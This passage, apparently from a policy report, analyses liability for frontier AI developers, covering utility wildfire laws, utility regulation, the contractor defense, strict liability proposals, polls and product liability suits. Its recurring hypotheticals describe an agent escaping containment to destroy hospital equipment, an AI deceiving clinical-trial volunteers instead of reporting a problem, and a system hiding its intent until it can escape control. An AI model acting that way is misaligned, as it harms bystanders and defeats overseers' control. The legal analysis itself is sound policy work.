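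PG&E's shares fell more than 18% on the next trading day and Edison's fell 24%, a loss of about $5 billion for each company, according to T&D World's *California Compromise on Wildfire Reform Leaves PG&E, Edison More Exposed*. PG&E had already warned that it might scale back an investment plan of more than $61 billion. The fall in share prices supports Newsom's claim that liability makes capital more expensive. It also suggests how much shareholders had hoped to gain from a plan under which insurers, towns and some survivors would have recovered less.

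### Protection in return for a safety plan

Other states have given utilities more protection. Fourteen states now have laws on wildfire mitigation plans, in which a utility sets out how it will trim trees, inspect lines and cut the power in dangerous weather. PNNL's *Laws and Legislation for Wildfire Mitigation Plans* (2025), a survey by a federal laboratory, found that laws reducing utilities' liability increased rapidly in 2025. Some of these laws give a safe harbor to utilities with an approved plan, but North Dakota's does not require a plan. South Dakota's governor signed a similar law in March 2026.

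The details of these limits matter a great deal to someone whose house has burned down. The table is based on *The fires next time*, a briefing for insurers by the law firm McDermott.

| State | What the utility gets | What the homeowner can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Utah | It is not negligent if its approved plan addressed the cause of the fire and it did the work | Sue over a cause the plan left out, or work left undone |
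| Idaho, Montana, Wyoming | Courts presume it was careful if it followed its plan | Try to prove negligence anyway |
| Texas | Protection if it followed its approved plan for the equipment that started or spread the fire | Sue if it did not |
| Arizona | A similar presumption, and no punitive damages | Try to prove negligence anyway |
| Kansas | Punitive damages of no more than $5 million | Sue for negligence in the usual way |

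Suppose a utility's approved plan promises to trim the trees along a line every two years. The utility does so, but during a severe drought a branch falls on the line and starts a fire. In Utah, a homeowner who sues over the damage probably loses. In Montana, she could still argue that a careful company would have trimmed more often that year or turned off the power. Both laws give the company a strong reason to finish the work it promised, which is an advantage over an unconditional waiver, but less reason to do anything the regulator did not think to ask for.

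Utilities helped bring about these laws. PacifiCorp, which operates in several western states, lobbied for liability bills in Idaho, Oregon and Washington and helped write them, according to records summarized in Thompson's *PacifiCorp writes wildfire liability-skirting legislation*. It had good reason to worry, because fires in 2020 and 2022 have led to liabilities of more than $1 billion in Oregon, where McDermott finds no comparable shield. Supporters in Arizona's legislature presented their law as protection for customers. That claim has some basis, since Rocky Mountain Power, part of PacifiCorp, asked for a 14% price increase in Wyoming and blamed liability insurance costs that had risen 1,888% in five years, according to e-mc2.gr's *Wyoming shields utility companies from wildfire-liability payouts*.

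Wyoming's consumer advocate, Anthony Ornelas, stressed that homeowners could still sue a company that designed its lines badly, overloaded them or neglected its safety work. But Victoria Stewart of Farmers Insurance told Wyoming lawmakers that the cost of fire damage would raise either electricity prices or home insurance premiums, Aspen Public Radio (2025) reports. Higher electricity prices would spread the cost across all of a utility's customers, while higher premiums would fall mostly on people in fire-prone areas. Uninsured households would have to cover their own losses.

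## Does a frontier AI developer resemble a utility?

Sam Altman expects AI to become a utility that people buy from OpenAI on a meter. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility* quotes him describing "a future where intelligence is a utility, like electricity or water" at an infrastructure summit hosted by the investment firm BlackRock in March 2026.

Altman was describing how OpenAI would charge for its models. A power company also sells by the meter, but it has to serve everyone in its area, and a regulator controls its prices. A developer with similar duties would be an AI utility and could then ask for a utility's protection from lawsuits.

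Opponents of a liability waiver argue that police, fire services and utilities get liability protection on conditions that AI labs do not meet. The argument has no clear author. Bessent made a similar point when he told Congress that the creators of AI should be liable for what they build, but the testimony FedScoop reported does not compare the labs with public services.

### What makes a business a utility

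There has never been a strict test for what counts as a utility, as the Vanderbilt law professor Ganesh Sitaraman explains in *AI as a Public Utility* (2026). American governments have applied utility rules to railroads and telephone companies, but also to blacksmiths and slaughterhouses. These businesses tend to supply something that many other businesses need, and to sell services rather than goods. Competition among them is usually weak, often because one or a few companies can serve the whole market efficiently or because customers can't easily switch.

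Frontier developers clearly supply something that other businesses need. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) reports that about half of the startups in two recent groups at Y Combinator, a startup investor, were building AI applications, mostly on other companies' models. Frontier developers also mostly sell a service, since they usually run the models themselves. A model published for download is more like a good, because the customer can run it without the developer.

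The evidence on competition is mixed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google took 88% of spending on access to models in 2025, by one investor's estimate. The market is concentrated, but a household usually has only one power company. The leader has also changed, with OpenAI's share falling from half at the end of 2023 to 27% two years later. Ramzanali and Rajan worry that a company could use even a brief lead to gain durable control of the market.

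Their main example is Windsurf, a startup whose software helps people write code. In 2025, after press reports that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf, Anthropic gave the startup five days' notice before ending its access to some Claude models. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Anthropic also had a competing coding product. Windsurf was able to switch to other models and survived, though some of its users left during the dispute. It now offers more than twenty models.

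Anthropic's decision makes sense for an ordinary company, but a power company could not disconnect a bakery just because a rival power company was about to buy it.

### Which rules would suit which part of the industry

The AI industry has four main layers: chips, cloud computing (data centers that rent out computing capacity), models, and applications. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) match the tools of utility law to these layers.

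Utility rules suit the cloud layer best. Computing capacity is a fairly uniform commodity, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the market. Equitable Growth's *The AI Technology Stack* (2025) points to high capital costs and to barriers that stop customers from switching. These companies also compete with some of their own customers. The Federal Trade Commission found that one large cloud company had given a startup lower priority for scarce chips in order to supply its partner, an AI developer.

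Railroads once created a similar problem when they secretly gave Standard Oil rebates of up to 50% while farmers paid the full price, as Tech Policy Press' *Why the Cloud Should Be a Public Utility* recounts. In 1906, Congress barred railroads from carrying most goods produced by companies in which they had a stake. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest a similar separation between cloud companies and the businesses that build on their clouds. Alternatively, cloud companies could keep those businesses but would have to treat all customers equally, at published prices. Separation is easier to enforce because a regulator only has to check what a company owns, while equal treatment requires it to monitor prices and quality.

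Narechania and Sitaraman also suggest a publicly owned cloud to compete with private ones, and common technical standards to make switching easier. For chips, they discuss subsidies, which could go to smaller companies as well as the leaders, and equal treatment of customers during shortages.

For models, they consider equal access and a common interface, so that an application built on an OpenAI model could easily switch to a Google one. Ramzanali and Rajan have drafted a similar law that would forbid developers to discriminate unreasonably between similar customers in access, price, speed or quality. Under it, Anthropic could not have cut off Windsurf, but a developer could still refuse unlawful uses and misuse that creates security risks. Matt Huber and Holly Buck's *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* (Jacobin, 2025) also proposes that regulators require reasonable prices for large AI systems.

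The main academic proposals for regulating AI developers like utilities don't offer them a limit on liability in return. Ramzanali and Rajan's draft has a general rule of conduct, transparency requirements and a list of banned practices. Narechania and Sitaraman even suggest that making cloud companies and developers liable for what their customers do could force them to screen users, though they acknowledge that the cost might keep new companies out of the market.

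However, a utility law could limit liability without mentioning it. Equal-treatment rules have traditionally required companies to file tariffs. If developers had to file their terms, they would probably include the liability caps they already put in customer contracts. A court might then apply those caps to people who had never agreed to them, as the Texas court did to the couple who had used the gas stove. To prevent this, legislators would need to specify that filing a tariff does not affect claims for injury or damage.

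### The conditions compared

The last column of the table assumes that Congress has imposed equal access and official oversight on frontier developers. The entries for fire services and power companies describe the usual position, which varies by state.

| | Fire service | Power company | Frontier developer today | Hypothetical AI utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to serve | To the public at large, rarely to an individual | To everyone in its area | None | To similar customers equally, with exceptions for dangerous uses |
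| Control of prices | Taxes pay for the service | A regulator sets them | None | Published prices, which a regulator might set |
| Control of entry | The government runs the service | Often an official monopoly | None | A license, if the law required one |
| Public accountability | Elections, budgets and internal discipline | Formal hearings and appeals to the courts | Safety reports and audits under some state laws | Hearings and inspections |
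| Own act or failure to help | Usually a failure to help | Both, but tariffs mainly limit liability for outages | Both | Both |
| Who else compensates victims | Property insurers, or whoever started the fire | Property insurers, and sometimes a wildfire fund | The victim's insurer, or sometimes a business customer | The same, unless the law creates a fund |
| Can victims sue for gross negligence? | Usually not, if the service owed them no duty | Usually, if they are customers | Yes, and for ordinary negligence | Depends on the law or tariff |

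A frontier developer today meets almost none of the conditions, and the difference in official control is especially large. In states with traditional regulation, a power company has to show in a formal proceeding that a new plant serves the public, and opponents can demand documents and call witnesses (Glosser, *How State Utility Regulators Are Shaping AI Infrastructure Deployment*, 2026). Even a data center's electricity supply can face this kind of review. Under an Idaho law due to take effect in July 2026, anyone who wants more than 50 megawatts needs a contract approved by the state commission and has to pay the full cost of the new power plants and lines. The developer does not need the commission's approval for the model it trains in that data center.

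An AI utility would have a better claim to protection, because it could no longer choose its customers freely. Suppose a company that tests hospital networks for security flaws asks a model to write software that breaks into them. A criminal might make the same request. If the law forces the developer to serve the testing company, and one of the company's employees then attacks a hospital, it would be harsh to make the developer pay the full $1.2 billion. Limiting the developer's liability for customers it had to accept would be a reasonable exchange. The limit would cover few cases, though, if the developer could refuse any request that looked dangerous.

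This exchange would not justify protecting the developer from liability for the runaway agent, because no customer asked for the attack. The closest comparison is a fire started by a power line, where a tariff gives the utility little protection from liability.

The utility comparison works better for an outage. If a developer's data center fails for six hours and a hospital can't use its scheduling software, the hospital is in much the same position as a shop that lost power in the 1977 New York blackout. But developers hardly need a waiver for this, because their contracts already cap such claims.

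### If essential services come to depend on AI

The strongest reason for the government to share the risk is that the country might not be able to do without these companies. Writing in RedState, Donald Kendal imagines a future in which banking, healthcare and defense rely on a few frontier developers. The government might treat those developers as indispensable national assets and protect them from catastrophic claims in return for close supervision. Kendal points to vaccines as a precedent. When lawsuits threatened the supply, Congress moved many injury claims into a federal compensation program and gave manufacturers considerable protection.

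Some industry officials have called for a government backstop, a promise to cover losses that companies and insurers cannot. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said in Hindustan Times that nobody sells the billions of dollars in coverage that the biggest developers would buy, so the government may be the only institution that can absorb the largest losses.

Hospitals that depend on a model need it to keep running. That is a good argument for a backstop, under which victims would still collect, but a much weaker one for a waiver, which protects the company's shareholders as well as the service. A service can continue through its provider's bankruptcy, as PG&E's electricity supply did. The vaccine precedent doesn't support a waiver either, because Congress gave injured people another way to claim compensation.

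Governments might also share the risk by buying part of the companies, but a large award to victims would then reduce the value of the government's shares. Kalash, in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, favors small public stakes as long as they don't shield companies from liability. He would have a separate public fund hold the shares, with limited voting rights.

### A fire service that uses a private model

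Suppose a city uses a frontier model to rank emergency calls. The model marks a report of smoke in an apartment as low priority, the fire engine arrives twenty minutes late, and a tenant is seriously burned.

The public duty rule would probably defeat the tenant's claim against the city, but it would not automatically protect the developer, a private company. The developer could argue, as the water company did in *Moch*, that it made its promise to the city and at most failed to provide a benefit. The tenant has a better case than Moch did because she was physically injured. American courts also sometimes hold a company liable to strangers when it takes on safety work for someone else and does it carelessly. Her claim would be strongest if she could show that a human dispatcher would have sent the engine at once, so that using the model made things worse.

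If she won, the developer might pay while the city that chose the software paid nothing. Developers would expect this and charge cities more or ask them for an indemnity. Taxpayers would then pay for some of the harm caused by late fire engines, and the public duty rule is meant to prevent them from having to do so. But the city would also have a financial reason to test the software before relying on it.

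Police officers who raid the wrong apartment because of a model's mistake may have qualified immunity, another protection that a developer would struggle to share. In *Richardson v. McKnight* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court refused that immunity to guards at a privately run prison in Tennessee. It reasoned in part that a company that competes for contracts and can buy insurance has other ways to keep its staff from becoming too timid. That reasoning also applies to a software company, although insurance for AI is currently scarce.

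### The government contractor defense

Companies that supply the federal government can sometimes use the government contractor defense, which comes from a lawsuit over a helicopter crash. In April 1983, a Marine helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia Beach during a training exercise. David Boyle, the co-pilot, survived the impact but could not get out and drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, a division of United Technologies, arguing that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outward, against the water pressure. A jury awarded him $725,000.

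In *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that state law cannot make a contractor liable for a design defect in military equipment if three conditions hold:

1. The United States approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the United States about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

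Justice Antonin Scalia, who wrote for the majority, wanted to protect the government's choices. The government is immune when its officials decide how to balance safety against military performance. If people could sue the contractor over the same decision, the contractor would raise its prices and the government would pay. The Court added the third condition because contractors would otherwise have had a reason to keep quiet about risks.

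Suppose the Forest Service subscribes to a standard frontier model and uses it to plan where to send fire crews. The model misreads a map and sends a crew into the path of a fire.

The developer would almost certainly fail the first condition. The Forest Service bought the same model as everybody else and did not approve its design. Scalia discussed a very similar case, in which an official orders stock helicopters by model number and their hatches happen to open outward. The government has no significant interest in that feature, so the manufacturer gets no protection. A contract that required only "accurate" maps would not be precise enough either. The developer would have a better argument if federal engineers had studied its test results and asked it to remove a safety check because it slowed the model down, but even then the defense would cover only claims about that check.

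Conformity is also hard to prove for a frontier model. An inspector can check a helicopter hatch against its drawing, but a model can give different answers to the same question. The developer may also have updated the model since the government approved it.

The developer could meet the third condition by giving the Forest Service its test results, including the bad ones. If the developer knew that the model often misread contour lines and didn't disclose this, it would lose the defense. But the condition covers only known dangers, so a developer that had never tested the model on maps would have nothing to disclose.

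Lower courts have disagreed about whether *Boyle* covers federal purchases other than military equipment. A company that supplies a city's fire department would have even more trouble using the decision, because it protects federal interests. In the example of the late fire engine, the developer would have to rely on state law or on any indemnity it had negotiated with the city.

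## What is the case for holding frontier developers liable?

The main argument for liability is that it gives a company a reason to prevent the harm it might cause, as long as prevention costs less than the damages it would expect to pay.

Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that a frontier developer's agent will escape from a test and destroy $1.2 billion of the hospital group's equipment. The expected harm is $24 million a year. A better containment system would cost $10 million a year and cut the chance to 0.5%, leaving $6 million of expected harm. The system would prevent $18 million of expected harm for $10 million, so society is better off with it. But the developer compares the system's cost with the damages it would have to pay itself.

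| The developer | Expected yearly cost without the safeguard | Expected yearly cost with it | Does it buy the safeguard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully liable | $24 million | $16 million | Yes |
| Protected by a waiver | Nothing | $10 million | No |
| Liable, but able to pay only $400 million | $8 million | $12 million | No |

These figures leave out lost customers and bad publicity, which also give a developer a reason to be careful. But without any liability, those losses would have to reach about $670 million per attack to justify the safeguard. A waiver like the one in SB 3444 would still leave a reckless developer liable, so managers who had already seen agents escape might buy the safeguard anyway.

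The waiver is worth $24 million a year to a developer without the safeguard, but only $6 million to a developer that has it. It therefore subsidizes more dangerous products more heavily, and a careful company has to compete against rivals that saved the $10 million. Josh Marshall, in Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability*, sees this as an old problem, and says that for the last quarter century Big Tech companies have imposed costs on others and never properly accounted for them.

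### Companies that can't pay

The $400 million company has a judgment-proof problem. It can lose at most $400 million, even if the attack causes $1.2 billion in damage, so the safeguard saves it only $6 million a year in expected payments. The company would need to have about $670 million at stake for the safeguard to be worth buying.

The leading developers have more than that, as Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement suggests, but they would have the same problem with a bigger disaster. A developer that could pay at most $100 billion would treat a $300 billion loss as if it were a $100 billion loss. Insurance can help, as *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) argues, but only up to the amount insurers will cover.

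This is a serious weakness of liability, but it doesn't support a waiver. If the same safeguard cost $5 million, the $400 million company would buy it, while a company with a waiver would still have no financial reason to.

### Slow courts and uncertain verdicts

The calculation also assumes that the developer pays promptly. The lawsuits against DuPont over jaw implants took ten years. If a developer discounts future payments by 10% a year and expects to pay seven years after an attack, the $18 million saving is worth only about $9.2 million today, and the safeguard no longer looks worthwhile. A court can offset the delay by adding interest to the award.

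Doubts about causation have a similar effect. The developer's saving falls to $9 million if it expects the hospital group to win only half the time. It buys the safeguard only if it expects to lose at least 56% of the time. It seems likely to expect that when the harm came from a runaway agent, because its own records should show what the agent did. It is less likely to expect that when a criminal used the model and might have caused the same harm without it.

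Some harms result too indirectly from a developer's actions for anyone to sue over them. Weil gives the example of a developer that publishes a powerful model and helps other companies catch up, which leads a leading lab to rush out a careless product. Someone injured by that product could not plausibly sue the first developer. He adds that nobody would have a tort claim over election interference by AI, though he doubts that this risk is very large.

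### Who can prevent the harm

One argument for making developers pay, rather than the businesses that use their models, is that those businesses usually can't retrain a model and know much less about how it behaves. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who gave developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies the main responsibility for most risks. It concluded that action by business customers and end users would come too late or be too small to deal with the most severe harms. The experts were assigning responsibility for preventing harm rather than a duty to pay for it, but the usual economic argument puts the cost on whoever can reduce the risk most cheaply. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, argues that developers should bear more liability as models become more autonomous, because the businesses operating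 them can then do less to prevent harm.

Holding the developer liable is also fairer to victims. The hospital group gained nothing from the developer's test and had no chance to refuse the risk. Trout cites the legal scholar George Fletcher's principle that people who impose far more risk on others than they receive in return should pay for the harm, even if they were careful. The hospital group's property insurer could cover the loss, but hospitals in general would then pay higher premiums for a risk that only the developer can reduce.

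Another advantage of liability is that lawmakers don't have to agree in advance on how dangerous AI is. In the podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil told Filan that the government also doesn't need to know which precautions will make a model safe. Liability leaves that problem to the companies, which have most of the expertise. A developer that considers the danger negligible should expect to pay almost nothing in damages, so it has little reason to object.

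But such a developer will also buy fewer safeguards. If its managers believe that the chance of an escape is 0.4% and that the containment system would cut it to 0.1%, they will expect the system to save only $3.6 million and will turn it down. If they are wrong and an attack follows, the hospital group gets compensation, but liability has failed to prevent the attack.

Liability may give the managers a reason to find out the true risk. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1992 that strict liability can do this, according to *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026). The paper's own model shows how a badly designed penalty can do the opposite. In it, a company divides its resources between developing a product and investigating whether it is harmful, and a regulator can fine the company only if somebody proves the harm. If the regulator would allow the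 product while the harm is unknown, an investigation can only lead to fines, so the company doesn't investigate. Strict liability for actual injuries is different because the company has to pay even if it never looked for the danger.

### Weil's case for strict liability

Weil thinks the negligence inquiry is too narrow. After a car crash, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether he needed such a large vehicle or whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Similarly, a court might ask whether a developer ran the usual tests, but not whether it should have released a model that nobody fully understood.

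Strict liability would make the developer consider that decision as well. After buying the containment system, it would still expect to pay $6 million a year for the remaining risk. If waiting six months for better tools would remove most of that risk, it would have a reason to wait even if no competitor did. Under negligence law, it would owe nothing for the remaining risk once a court accepted that it had taken reasonable care. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023) proposed a more modest rule, closer to negligence, under which regulators would hold developers accountable for harm they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented.

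Weil expects critics to object that strict liability would hold back useful products. He answers that it would do so only when the expected damages came close to the benefits, and that society should want caution in those cases. His answer is convincing if the developer earns most of the benefit, as it might with an agent sold to businesses at a high price. It is much less convincing for a chatbot that sends someone with chest pain to the emergency room, because the user gets nearly all of that benefit.

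Other legal scholars would use strict liability more selectively. Logue (2026), in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, asks what kind of risk remains after precautions, who can reduce it and who can insure it. He would not apply strict liability to AI financial advice, because a market crash hits many customers at once and the developer can't control it. The developer of a runaway agent can reduce the risk but would have trouble insuring the largest losses. Wu, in *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, rejects strict liability based only on calling AI "high-risk" and prefers a fault standard, which lets courts examine what each party did.

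Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, identifies a problem with strict liability under the 1998 Restatement, which treats a product as malfunctioning if it departs from what its maker intended. A developer that adds a filter to block malicious software intends the filter to work every time, so each failure counts as a malfunction, however well the developer designed the filter. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax" on safety measures and would instead ask whether the filter was more dangerous than consumers would expect after an adequate warning. This test suits customers better than the hospital group, which never received a warning. Weil's proposal would avoid the problem by making the developer liable with or without a filter.

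### Punitive damages for near misses

The threat of having to pay compensation cannot deter a company from causing a disaster after which nobody is left to sue or the courts no longer function. Weil proposes charging developers for such risks earlier, through punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse.

Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial and can't find enough volunteers. Instead of reporting the problem, it manipulates people into taking part, and some of them suffer severe side effects. A court could award them compensation in the ordinary way. But neither the developer nor the drug company wanted the system to deceive people, and a more capable system with the same flaw might have done far more damage. Weil would add punitive damages for that larger risk.

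In the interview with Filan, Weil suggests how a court might calculate these damages. Suppose that when a developer released a model, the odds of a disaster with a million deaths were one in 10,000, and the odds of human extinction were one in a million. The expected number of deaths is 100 from the smaller disaster and about 8,000 from extinction. American regulators value a life at $10 million, so the total expected harm is about $81 billion, which Weil would spread across the smaller cases that reach court.

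Almost all of that sum depends on the estimated chance of extinction, which experts dispute more than any other estimate. If the jury put the chance at one in a billion, the total would fall to about $1.1 billion. Weil accepts that juries would make mistakes, but he argues that they need only be right on average, since a developer responds to the damages it expects. The research on hindsight gives some reason to doubt that the errors would cancel out. These punitive damages also give up part of liability's main practical advantage, because a court can't set them without estimating how likely extinction is. It can order compensation for the wrecked machines without that estimate.

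The proposal also depends on how often near misses happen. Weil told Filan that the largest insurance policies currently cover around $10 billion. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, and a developer can pay up to $10 billion for each near miss, the damages can account for a catastrophe that costs up to $10 trillion, roughly the value of a million lives. If there are only ten near misses for every catastrophe, the damages can account for only $100 billion.

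Recent events suggest that small failures are fairly common. By late August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had all disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents within a few weeks, according to LawAI (2026). But not every failure injures someone who can sue. Weil also worries about a system that behaves well until it has a chance to escape human control, which might give no warning. He expects damages to deter governments less than companies, so the threat of damages might have had little effect on the AI Security Institute, which is a government body.

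Current law also restricts punitive damages. Courts award them only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits how large they can be relative to the compensation. If a near miss cost its victims $1 million and the limit was nine times that amount, the developer would pay at most $9 million in punitive damages. A state could lower the fault threshold but not remove the constitutional limit.

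### Extreme risks in an economic model

In *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, Chen and Hua studied a similar idea with a mathematical model of products that work partly by themselves, such as self-driving vehicles. These products can cause ordinary accidents, but they may also carry a risk of harm so large that full liability is impractical.

Chen and Hua found that society can gain if companies pay more than the actual harm in ordinary accidents. The extra payment discourages companies from making their products too autonomous, and this benefit can outweigh the loss from reduced research. If the research reduces AI's risks in general, a well-designed rule can produce both the right amount of autonomy and the right research.

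However, liability can't make research aimed specifically at extreme risk fully efficient, and Chen and Hua concluded in the version published in *The Economic Journal* that regulations limiting the risk can do better. The hospital example suggests why. Better containment prevents small escapes as well as large ones, so it saves the developer money on small claims, but a safeguard that helps only in a disaster too large for anyone to pay for saves the developer almost nothing.

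This result applies to a simplified market and is not evidence of how AI companies behave. But it identifies a gap in Weil's proposal, because higher damages for small accidents encourage only the precautions that would have prevented small accidents. Ramakrishnan reaches a similar conclusion through legal analysis, and considers it urgent that government bodies or neutral experts check that developers are investigating and reducing the risks before harm occurs.

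Weil doesn't object to such rules, but he wants any statute that creates them to explicitly preserve tort claims. Drugs are a precedent for this combination, since the FDA reviews them before sale and, as Lawfare notes, they are also subject to product liability.

### The Future of Life Institute's bill

In July 2026, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology published a strict liability bill for states to adopt. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) would declare the development, training and release of frontier models to be abnormally dangerous. Developers would be liable without proof of fault if their models caused any of these harms:

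- the deaths of at least 100 people;
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- more than $1 billion of property damage.

The thresholds are similar to those in SB 3444, but they have the opposite effect. If the runaway agent destroys $1.2 billion of equipment, the hospital group can recover all of it without proving negligence. If the agent destroys $0.9 billion, the group has to prove negligence or a product defect, unless the court decides that its hospitals are critical infrastructure.

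The developer could not argue in its defense that the agent acted autonomously or unexpectedly. If one developer had built its model on another's, both could be liable for the full amount, and they could then divide it according to how much each contributed. A developer that published a model for download would be liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes involving that model or any model derived from it. Business customers, cloud companies, users and universities would not be liable under the bill, although other laws would still apply to them. The bill would also override contracts in which a customer promises to pay the developer's liabilities. A companion bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would instead designate frontier models as products.

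In a summary of the strict liability bill, the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that proving negligence is "an impossible burden" because the evidence is inside the developers' labs. That is an exaggeration, because claimants who sue can demand internal documents. But this is slow and expensive, and the hospital group would need far fewer documents if it didn't have to prove fault. It would still have to prove that the model caused the damage, and the bill would leave much of that argument unresolved in the case of the criminal who asked for malicious software.

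The bill has a drafting problem that could affect ordinary chatbots. It counts deaths from all of a developer's models over any twelve-month period. A chatbot that gives medical advice to a hundred million people could plausibly contribute to 100 deaths in a year while saving many more lives. The developer would then be strictly liable for the deaths and get no credit for the lives saved. It could avoid this liability by making the chatbot refuse medical questions.

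The bill also targets the harms for which liability works least well. Strict liability would begin at $1 billion, so it would apply to the disasters companies are least likely to be able to pay for, and the bill does not require developers to carry insurance. However, it does reach a parent company that directs a developer's day-to-day work, which makes it harder to hide assets behind a small subsidiary. For a leading developer, the bill would work best for losses that are very large but still payable, like the hospital group's.

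### Teachout's case against special exemptions

The law professor Zephyr Teachout opposes a separate legal regime for AI. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), she argues that AI companies' requests for an antitrust exemption, a special regulator and the preemption of state laws would free them from the law that governs everyone else. She traces this attitude to the early internet. For three decades, a federal law, Section 230, protected online platforms from many ordinary negligence and product claims, and investors and executives became used to that protection.

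Teachout expects liability to work largely through investors. A company that wants to sell shares to the public has to disclose serious risks. She argues that if it admits its product might cause a catastrophe it would have to pay for, investors will refuse to fund the company and it won't build the product.

Investors' behavior supports part of this argument. California power companies' shares fell after Newsom retreated on wildfire liability, which shows that shareholders care about such losses. But Anthropic warned investors that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident and still went ahead with preparations for a stock market listing. Shareholders can lose no more than they invested, so they have little reason to distinguish between a disaster that bankrupts the company and one ten times worse.

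Teachout is more persuasive about enforcement. A single federal regulator could come under the influence of the companies it supervises, while fifty state attorneys general and thousands of potential claimants are much harder to control. She also notes that lawsuits forced drugmakers to disclose risks that regulators had overlooked, and she credits liability with making cars safer.

Teachout's claim that the companies want to escape tort law is harder to support. The antitrust exemption would not affect an injured person's claim, though a broad preemption law might. OpenAI had also withdrawn its support for the Illinois waiver by the time she wrote. Caitlin Niedermeyer, who had testified for SB 3444, told the state senate in May that "we do not support the liability safe harbor" (Miller, 2026, *It's just a bill*). Two months after Teachout's article, Amodei wrote that AI regulation should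 not weaken tort liability. Teachout's general argument against a waiver doesn't depend on who is asking for one.

### What polls show

Polls consistently find that Americans want AI companies to be liable for harm, but most of the polls' sponsors have a position on AI policy, and the questions vary in quality.

Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, published *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults that the Bullfinch Group conducted online in September 2025. In the survey, 59% chose a statement that people harmed by "misleading, illegal, or otherwise faulty recommendations" should be able to hold developers or the businesses using AI liable, while 20% agreed that Congress should protect AI companies if their services cause unintended harm, and 21% were unsure. The wording favored liability, because the statement for protection gave helping someone build or use a biological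 or chemical weapon as an example of unintended harm.

The Secure AI Project reported even stronger opposition to a waiver in Illinois. Its policy director, Scott Wisor, told Wired that 90% of the people the group asked opposed exempting AI companies from liability, according to Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026). The figure deserves less weight because Wisor was arguing against SB 3444 at the time and did not give the exact question or the sample size.

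In a poll by The Argument, 79% of voters said a company should "definitely" or "probably" be legally liable if following its chatbot's advice leads to harm. In the same poll, 75% would hold chatbots that give medical advice to the same standards as medical professionals, and 73% would do the same for financial advice. Support barely differed between Trump and Harris voters.

The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans in a national sample and additional samples from Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Tennessee, Utah and Michigan. Most supported penalizing AI companies for harm, according to its report *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*. The institute's *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* reports that Trump voters in Republican states were more supportive of candidates who would make AI companies liable.

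These questions don't distinguish between negligence and strict liability, or measure whether people would accept higher prices or fewer services in return. The issue may also decide few votes. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters from May and June 2026, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

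## How far does existing product liability law reach AI developers?

Most Americans want AI companies to pay for harm, but an injured person still has to win under rules that courts developed for products such as ladders, heaters and cars. By early December 2026, none of the leading suits against AI developers had produced a finding of liability. Judges had let some of them continue, which is a much smaller victory because the claimants still have to prove their allegations. The Dispatch explains that when a defendant asks for an early dismissal, the judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether the claimant could win.

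### Product or service

Sewell Setzer, a Florida boy, began using Character.AI shortly after he turned 14 in April 2023. The app lets users talk with chatbots that play characters. He later killed himself, and his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its founders, and Google. She alleged that the company had designed its chatbots to pass as real people and even as lovers.

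In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, she treated the app as a product for claims about flaws in the app itself, but not for claims about the "ideas or expressions" that users encountered in it. On that reasoning, an app that never checks its users' ages could be a defective product, but a parent could not bring a product liability claim over an opinion that a character expressed.

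Futurism reports that Conway dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress but kept the product claims against Google and the founders. *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* discusses one of the questions about Google, which was whether the supplier of a language model can be liable as the maker of a component. The answer matters to frontier developers because many other companies build apps on their models.

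The *Garcia* ruling came from a single trial judge, so other courts don't have to follow it, and the parties settled before the court reached the merits. *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, a defense-side article on Mondaq, describes the product question as still open after *Garcia*. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, raises the possibility that early wins like this one are giving claimants false hope.

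Van der Merwe and colleagues report that before *Garcia*, courts most often held that software was not a product unless it was part of a physical one. OpenAI takes a similar position, describing ChatGPT in court filings as a "software based service". National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) predicts that this description will decide the cases against OpenAI if a court accepts it. Such a ruling would end the product claims, but the claimants could still sue for negligence, which also applies to services.

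### A safer design

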